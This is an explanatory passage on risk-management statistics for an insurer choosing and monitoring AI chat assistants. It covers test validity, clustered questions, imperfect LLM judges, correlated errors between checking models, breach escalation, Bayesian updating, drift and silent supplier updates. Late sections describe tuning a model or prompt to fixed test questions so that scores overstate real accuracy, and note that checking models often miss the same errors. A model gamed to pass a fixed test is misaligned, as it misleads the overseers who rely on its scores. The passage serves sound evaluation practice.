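Here α is the limit on the rate and δ is the permitted chance of error. As *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM-based Code Generation* (2026) explains, the user specifies both. The insurer's board could state its risk appetite with the same two numbers. Because the guarantee covers all the settings kept, the insurer may choose whichever it prefers without a new test, such as setting 4 for its few refusals.

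This sequence can stop too early when there is a second limit. If needless refusals must also stay below 10 per cent, setting 1 fails at once and testing stops before it reaches setting 4, which probably meets both limits. *Pareto Testing*, which Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues introduced in 2022, solves this by splitting the data in two. It uses the first part to drop dominated settings and order the rest, starting with the one most likely to meet every limit. It then tests them in that order on the second part until one fails. The insurer would use its first 1,000 questions to put setting 4 at the front, then test it on 1,000 new ones. The guarantee still holds because the new questions did not influence the order.

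Farzaneh and Simeone (2026) bring together these methods and their successors in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection*. One successor, which they apply to choosing the instructions for a language model, replaces the single sequence with a graph showing which settings are likely to be more reliable than others. Another limits a quantile of the losses instead of the average, which would suit an insurer more worried about a few very expensive errors than many cheap ones. A firm can also choose a weaker guarantee, which limits the expected share of bad settings among those it keeps. This lets more settings through, but it is less suitable for a firm that will use only one, since that one may be bad.

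All these guarantees assume that the test questions and real questions are *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their joint probability. If the insurer launches a new flood policy after the test, the guarantees don't cover questions about it. They also can't correct a bad choice of α, and the insurer's 5 per cent limit is still partly based on a guess.

### Questions that come in clusters

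The calculations so far treat each question as a separate piece of evidence. Suppose instead that the insurer's 1,000 questions consist of 100 policy clauses with ten wordings each. A model that misreads a clause will probably get most of its ten wordings wrong, so the test contains much less information than its length suggests. A common adjustment is:

effective number of questions = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

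*m* is the number of questions in each cluster and *r* is the correlation between answers within a cluster. With ten wordings per cluster and a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 questions give about as much information as 182 independent ones. This raises Model B's upper bound from 5.7 to about 7.8 per cent.

The loss can be larger. *evalci* cites research by Miller in which the *standard error*, the typical size of a random error in the score, was more than three times as large after correcting for clusters. If the standard error triples, 1,000 clustered questions measure the score only as precisely as about 111 independent ones. Asking a model the same question five times also creates a cluster, as does building thousands of automated attacks from a dozen templates.

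Researchers don't fully agree on the best remedy. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* recommends intervals based on the effective number of examples. In simulations with clustered questions, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* found that only a Bayesian method with an explicit model of the clusters gave reliable intervals at every sample size tested. Either method requires the result for each question and a record of which questions belong together, so a buyer who gets only a percentage from a vendor can't make the adjustment.

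Clustering is less of a problem if the test covers every clause in the policy, in proportion to how often customers ask about each one, because the insurer then doesn't have to guess how the model would do on clauses it left out. But if the insurer picked 100 clauses from a much larger set, it will learn more from adding new clauses than from rewording questions about the same ones.

### Errors by automatic judges

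To avoid hundreds of hours of marking, the insurer could have a language model judge the answers. The judge will make mistakes of its own, and when most answers are right, even a small rate of false alarms has a large effect. Suppose the judge catches 80 per cent of wrong answers but also marks 3 per cent of right answers as wrong. Model A, with a true rate of 4 per cent, would then appear to have a rate of:

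0.04 × 80 + 0.96 × 3 ≈ 6.1 per cent

Almost half of the apparent errors are false alarms, and A seems to breach the threshold. A lenient judge can make a model that breaches the threshold seem to meet it. If the judge raised no false alarms but missed 30 per cent of wrong answers, a true error rate of 6 per cent would be measured as 4.2 per cent.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a correction:

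true share correct = (share judged correct + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*Sensitivity* is the share of correct answers that the judge marks as correct, and *specificity* is the share of wrong answers it marks as wrong. The judge marks 93.92 per cent of model A's answers as correct, so the formula gives (0.9392 + 0.80 − 1) ÷ (0.97 + 0.80 − 1), or 96 per cent, which is model A's true accuracy.

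The insurer must estimate both of the judge's rates by having people check a sample of its verdicts, and the correction is very sensitive to those estimates. If the insurer believed that false alarms occurred 2 per cent of the time instead of 3, it would put model A's rate of wrong answers at 5.2 per cent and reject it. If people checked 300 right answers and found nine false alarms, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.6 to 5.6 per cent. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that corrected scores can become unstable when the human-checked sample is small, and that diagnostics can reveal a poor judge but can't fully compensate for it.

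In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) study the insurer's exact problem of verifying that a failure rate is below a threshold when the judge is imperfect. They work out when a test that uses the judge's many verdicts is more likely to pass a good model than one that relies only on direct evaluation. They also find a significant gap between practical methods and an ideal one that knows the judge's error rates perfectly. An automatic judge therefore reduces human marking, but the insurer still has to pay for enough human checks to know how good the judge is. The insurer should check the judge separately on each shortlisted model, as it should with its human reviewers.

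### Fixing the rules before seeing the results

Model A misses the limit so narrowly that someone who wanted it to pass could easily find a way to pass it afterwards. It fails at 95 per cent confidence, where its upper bound is 5.1 per cent, but passes at 90 per cent, where the bound is 4.9 per cent. It would also pass at 95 per cent if a claims manager reclassified two of its 40 wrong answers as acceptable. Either change might be reasonable in itself, but nobody would have proposed it if A had got only 30 answers wrong.

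The FSB advises setting thresholds before seeing a model's outputs, which would prevent some of this. It accepts that this may be harder for some kinds of AI, such as agents, where testers have to judge the steps as well as the outcome. The insurer should also fix the number of questions, the confidence level, the treatment of ambiguous answers and the list of candidates in advance. Otherwise it could keep the threshold at 5 per cent and adjust these to get the result it wanted.

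If a tester keeps adding questions to an ordinary test until a model passes, every extra look at the results gives a bad model another chance to pass by luck. Farzaneh and Simeone describe methods that remain valid however often the tester looks, some of which work like a series of bets. Suppose the insurer starts with an imaginary stake of £1, adding about 1 per cent for each correct answer and removing a fifth for each wrong one. If the model's true error rate is 5 per cent or more, these bets are fair at best, so the stake has at most a one-in-twenty chance of ever reaching £20. The insurer can stop and accept the model as soon as the stake reaches £20. If model C's true error rate is 1.5 per cent, this would typically take about 430 questions, and the insurer could leave the rest unmarked.

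A firm can revise a threshold it fixed in advance. The FSB notes that firms generally review their thresholds periodically to confirm they are still appropriate. If the insurer changes its limit because it has learned more about how often errors cause a loss, it should apply the new limit to every candidate, including those it has already rejected.

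## Keeping to the tolerance across many uses and over time

The insurer's tests cover one assistant at one moment. Suppose the first assistant goes well and the insurer adds four more, for brokers, claims handlers, complaints and renewals. Each of the five could meet its own threshold, but the total number of customers who lose money because of them could still be higher than the board would accept. An assistant that met its threshold at launch could also get worse later, even if nobody at the insurer changed anything.

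### Dividing the appetite into limits

Under the FSB's 2013 principles, a firm first sets its total risk appetite and then allocates it to business lines and subsidiaries, with input from managers as well as the board. Suppose the insurer's board accepts that wrong answers from all its assistants combined may cause at most 100 customers a year to lose more than £500, and gives each assistant a risk limit of 20 such customers.

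The insurer can raise one assistant's limit without changing the total. The FSB suggests reducing the risk in another unit, or transferring the part of another unit's limit that it doesn't need. If the claims assistant runs on model C and the insurer expects it to cause 6 losses a year, the insurer could transfer 10 of the 20 losses in its limit to the brokers' assistant. The insurer should first ask whether the brokers' assistant is useful enough to justify 10 more losses.

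Average losses can be added across assistants, but adding their allowances for bad years can set the combined limit too high. An assistant with 20 expected losses a year will cause 28 or fewer in at least 95 per cent of years. Five allowances of 28 add up to 140, but if the five assistants fail independently, they will together cause 117 or fewer in at least 95 per cent of years, because one assistant's bad year usually coincides with better years for others. A board that reacted only to a total above 140 could overlook a real problem.

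### When several assistants fail together

If the five assistants fail independently, the chance of more than 130 losses in a year is about 0.2 per cent. But suppose all five run on the same model, and there is a 10 per cent chance each year that an update from the supplier doubles its error rate from January. If that happens, the insurer should expect 200 losses that year and would almost certainly exceed 130. The overall chance of exceeding 130 in a year is therefore about 10 per cent, even though every assistant passed its own test.

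Buying five different models does not remove this risk. The last row of the table assumes that each model has an independent 10 per cent chance of a harmful update.

| Arrangement | Average losses a year | Chance of more than 130 | Chance of more than 160 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harmful updates | 100 | 0.2% | almost none |
| All five on one model | 110 | 10% | 10% |
| Each on a different model | 110 | 12% | 0.8% |

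With five models, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one gets worse in a given year, but several rarely do so in the same year. The insurer would have slightly more years with more than 130 losses and far fewer with more than 160. It would also have to manage five contracts and five sets of tests. A small insurer might reasonably prefer a single supplier and a good plan for leaving it. In its June consultation, the FSB says that firms using outside AI for important, high-risk work develop exit strategies, which may include switching to another supplier or doing the work by hand.

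The Federal Reserve includes reliance on common assumptions, data or methods in aggregate model risk. Its guidance does not cover chat assistants, but the same risk applies to them. The insurer based all five limits on the same guess that 4 per cent of missed errors cause a loss. If the true figure is 8 per cent, it should expect 200 losses a year whichever suppliers it uses. The five assistants may also share policy documents and reviewers. The FSB's 2013 principles call for stress tests of the whole firm as well as its parts. The insurer could run a simple one by listing everything that two or more assistants share and working out the total losses if each item failed.

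### Whether different models make different mistakes

The insurer might use a second model to check the first one's answers. This works only if the two make different mistakes, and recent evidence suggests that models often make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Among 71 models on a leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. The more accurate the models were, the more their errors agreed, even when they came from different companies.

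That figure describes what happens once both models are wrong. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, also study how often both are wrong together, which depends on their error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ and on the correlation *ρ* between their errors:

chance that both are wrong = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

They asked 15 open-weight models to judge claims as true or false, and found an average correlation of 0.25 between the models' errors. Suppose the errors of models A and C have the same correlation, and the insurer replaces its reviewers with model C, which checks A's answers about coverage. Since C gets only 1.5 per cent of questions wrong, a manager might expect it to miss 1.5 per cent of A's errors. By the formula, both models are wrong on about 0.66 per cent of questions, so C misses about 16 per cent of A's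 errors. Expected losses would be 26 a year instead of the 2.4 the manager had hoped for.

Choosing models from different families helps less than one might expect. In one comparison, based on the models' internal activity instead of their written answers, it lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent, and it rose slightly when the activity was read in another way. A pair with less correlated errors can still fail together as often if one of the models is less accurate.

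Larger panels have the same weakness. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. The formula for clustered test questions also applies to clustered judges, and gives 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. All nine models were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced less than one such case. The best single model did about as well as the panel or better in every test.

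Correlations between pairs can also understate how often a whole group fails. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found that 67 models all got the same mathematics question wrong 5.2 per cent of the time, while their pairwise correlations predicted 2.3 per cent. The finding rests on only 17 questions, so the true figure could be from 3 to 8 per cent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even higher correlations, from 0.74 to 0.82, between the forecasting errors of models from three developers, although some of the models had probably seen some of the answers in training.

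None of these studies used questions about insurance, but the insurer can check its own test results for shared errors. Model A got 40 of its 1,000 test questions wrong and model C got 15 wrong. If the models answered the same questions and their errors were independent, they would probably share one error or none. With a correlation of 0.25 between their errors, they would share about seven.

### Warning levels and who must act

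Once the assistants are running, the insurer needs to know when losses are approaching the limit. In *Staging Cybersecurity Risks for Enterprise Risk Management and Governance Oversight*, Quinn, Ivy and colleagues (2025) suggest a KRI on each side of a tolerance. With the 14-day deadline for patching critical flaws, the *leading* KRI counts important systems still unpatched after 10 days, while managers can still act in time. The *lagging* KRI counts those unpatched after 15 days, when the organisation has already exceeded its tolerance. The leading KRI can wait for the regular report, but the lagging KRI needs a separate one.

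Losses are harder to monitor than patches because they vary by chance. Suppose an assistant is exactly at its limit, where the insurer expects 5 losses a quarter. Chance alone would produce 9 or more in about 7 per cent of quarters. The insurer could treat 9 as a warning and 12 as a breach.

| Losses in a quarter | Chance if 5 is the true average | Chance if the average has doubled to 10 |
|---|---|---|
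| 9 or more (warning) | 7% | 67% |
| 12 or more (breach) | 0.5% | 30% |

With five such assistants, there is a 76 per cent chance of at least one false warning a year, so a warning should start an investigation and not shut down the assistant. A count of 12 is rarely a false alarm, but if losses doubled, the count would still stay below 12 in seven out of ten quarters.

Reviewers' corrections are a faster signal because they are much more common. An assistant that gets 5 per cent of coverage questions wrong will produce about 87 corrections a week, and a doubling of that number would be obvious within a week or two. Corrections don't show which errors reviewers miss, so the insurer should keep planting known errors in the reviewers' queue and treat the share they miss as a KCI with its own warning level.

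The FSB's 2013 principles also specify who must act. The manager of a business line deals with a breach and promptly reports it to the chief risk officer and senior management. The chief risk officer tells the board and the chief executive about any material breach that could take the firm beyond its risk appetite. The chief executive sets the policy for notifying the board and the supervisor of serious breaches, and internal audit checks that managers report breaches properly. If the insurer records 9 losses, it could require the head of customer service to look for a cause within two weeks. At 12, the chief risk officer could restrict the assistant to routine questions until someone finds the cause.

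### Replacing the guess with data

The 9 losses are also the insurer's first real evidence about its guess, made when it selected a model, that 4 per cent of missed errors would lead to a loss. In one quarter, an assistant at its limit gives 1,250 wrong answers to coverage questions, and reviewers miss about 125 of them. Nine losses from 125 missed errors is 7.2 per cent. It would be rash to abandon the experts' judgement after one quarter or to ignore the losses.

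*Bayesian updating* combines an earlier estimate with new data according to how much information each contains. A simple way to do this is to treat the guess as if it came from a small earlier sample. Suppose the insurer gives it the weight of 50 missed errors, 2 of which caused a loss. This is an estimate of 4 per cent with a plausible range from about 0.5 to 11 per cent, somewhat lower than the experts' range of 1 to 16. The insurer then adds the new data:

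updated chance of a loss = (2 + 9) ÷ (50 + 125) ≈ 6.3 per cent

threshold on wrong answers = 20 ÷ (100,000 × 0.10 × 0.063) ≈ 3.2 per cent

Models A and B, which are wrong 4 and 4.5 per cent of the time, met the old threshold of 5 per cent, but only model C meets the new one. If losses continued at 9 a quarter for a full year, the estimate would rise to 38 ÷ 550, or 6.9 per cent, and the original guess would make up less than a tenth of the evidence. If there were instead 5 losses in each of the next three quarters, the estimate would fall to 4.7 per cent and the threshold would rise to 4.2 per cent, so model A would pass again. One quarter's data is enough reason to retest and tighten the safeguards, but perhaps not to replace the supplier.

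Before it sees any losses, the insurer should decide how much weight to give the guess. Otherwise, a manager who wanted to keep model A could claim after seeing them that the guess deserved the weight of 500 missed errors. The updated estimate would then be only 4.6 per cent and the threshold 4.3, which A meets.

Losses discovered late can also distort the update. If half of all losses take more than a quarter to discover, 9 known losses mean about 18 in total. The insurer should record each loss under the date of the wrong answer and assume that recent quarters look better than they were.

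### Telling learning from drift

This update assumes that the insurer is learning about a chance of loss that stays constant. In *drift*, the risk itself changes, so old data can be misleading.

Suppose three quarters bring 5 losses each and the fourth brings 15. The insurer's estimate is 5.8 per cent from the pooled data for the year, but 12 per cent from the fourth quarter alone. Fifteen or more losses in a quarter would be extremely unlikely if the average were still 5, so something has probably changed. If losses stayed at 15 a quarter for another year, the pooled estimate would still be only 8.8 per cent. The insurer should find out when the change happened and give little weight to earlier data.

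It also needs to find out what changed. Rerunning the original test questions would show whether the model has become less accurate. Planting errors would show whether reviewers are missing more of them, and a sample of conversations would show whether customers are asking more coverage questions or harder ones. If none of these has changed, a missed error may have become more harmful. For example, after a storm, more customers would rely on answers about flood cover.

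### When the supplier changes the model

Suppliers can cause drift. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined the public documentation and terms of nine companies that offer their own models through an online interface. All nine provide dated or numbered versions, but only five document a version that customers can pin (keep using unchanged). Only two publish a central list of which version each general model name currently refers to. None gives outsiders a way to verify that they are using the same model as in the company's published safety tests.

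Model names that don't specify a version are risky for a buyer who has tested only one version. DeepSeek has offered "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 but has replaced the model behind that name several times. An insurer that tested it in spring could be using a different model by autumn without changing its own software.

Undisclosed changes seem to be common. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 online model services over more than four months, which detected 37 suspected changes across 29 of them. Thirty-four of these changes affected open-weight models, where users might expect more stability. The method detects changes in a model's output but doesn't measure whether the output got worse, so most of these changes may have been harmless.

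Pinning a model version doesn't protect a buyer from changes to the software around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three such changes in March and April 2026, which made its coding tool and two related products worse for some users. They did not affect the interface through which firms call the models directly. Even a supplier that tests carefully can miss problems that its customers notice. One of the changes, an instruction to keep answers short, passed several weeks of internal tests, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3 per cent drop for two models, and Anthropic removed the instruction. Another, a bug that made the model lose its earlier reasoning, got past human and automated reviews. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Model output quality* reported an earlier incident that lowered the quality of some models' output.

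The FSB's consultation describes banks that require suppliers to notify them of changes, watch release notes for new AI features and schedule regular reassessments. A buyer should also get written permission to test. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies they examined have terms that restrict benchmarking or prohibit competitive uses in a way that may discourage outside testing.

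### Retesting each version

*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes that buyers treat a new model version like any other software update. Automatic checks would test it against the buyer's safety and performance standards. If it failed, they would block it until someone had reviewed it. The paper cites a finding that the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52 to 10 per cent between March and June 2023, with no change of version number. The researchers who measured this attributed it largely to formatting mistakes. A person could have corrected these easily, but an automated system would have failed, so the same update can be trivial in one use and serious in another.

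Retesting will sometimes block a good update. Under the strict rule of at most 38 wrong answers in 1,000, a model with a true error rate of 3 per cent passes 94 per cent of the time. If the supplier released six equally good versions in a year, the chance of all six passing would be about 69 per cent. A blocked update does little harm if the insurer can stay on the old version while it retests the new one with more questions, but it becomes a problem when the supplier retires the old one.

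A test also becomes less reliable with repeated use. Suppose the insurer sends the supplier the 40 questions that model A got wrong, and the supplier corrects the answers to 30 of them. The next version gets only 10 of the same 1,000 questions wrong, an apparent error rate of 1 per cent. But if the supplier fixed those answers and nothing else, the model will still get about 4 per cent of new questions wrong. The insurer can cause the same problem by rewriting its own standing instructions until the assistant passes. The insurer should therefore keep some questions hidden from both the supplier and its own developers, and add new ones from recent conversations. If a model does much better on the old questions than on the new ones, its developers have probably tuned it to the test, or customers have started asking harder questions.

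### Changing a threshold after a breach

When someone suggests a looser limit after a bad quarter, the insurer can judge the suggestion by separating the tolerance from the selection threshold. The tolerance of 20 losses is the board's value judgement, while the threshold of 5 per cent is calculated from that tolerance and estimates of the facts. New data about harm can therefore change the threshold while the tolerance stays the same. In the example, 9 losses instead of 5 lowered the threshold from 5 to 3.2 per cent. If a manager responds to the same 9 losses by proposing a threshold of 6 per cent, the losses don't support the proposal, because they are not evidence that the assistant is safer. Unless the manager can point to better safeguards or lower exposure, the proposal is a request for a higher tolerance and should go to the board as one.

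The board could fairly raise the tolerance if, for example, the telephone staff caused more losses than the assistant. Quinn and colleagues want senior leaders to ask whether their constraints are too strict to let the organisation pursue its opportunities. The board should be more suspicious of small, frequent increases. A tolerance that rises by 10 per cent a year goes from 20 losses to 32 in five years, and a board that would have refused 12 extra losses in a single step may not notice that it has accepted them.

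The EU's move to lift its cap on self-parking vehicles is a documented case of a changed limit. The European Commission justified the change by citing ready technology and new international rules rather than a measured crash rate. The case for the change therefore rests on better technology and stronger safeguards, and skeptics can check whether these are good enough.

Anthropic's report gives a smaller example, about a product setting rather than a risk limit. In March 2026, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning in its coding tool because some users were waiting so long that the program seemed frozen. In its tests, the lower setting had given slightly worse results with much shorter delays. Users complained that the tool seemed less intelligent, and most had kept the new default even though they could change it. Anthropic reversed the decision about a month later and called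 it "the wrong tradeoff". Because the company had recorded what it expected to gain and lose, it could compare the complaints with those expectations. Each time the insurer changes a threshold, it could likewise record how many losses it expects in the next two quarters and how many would make it change back.
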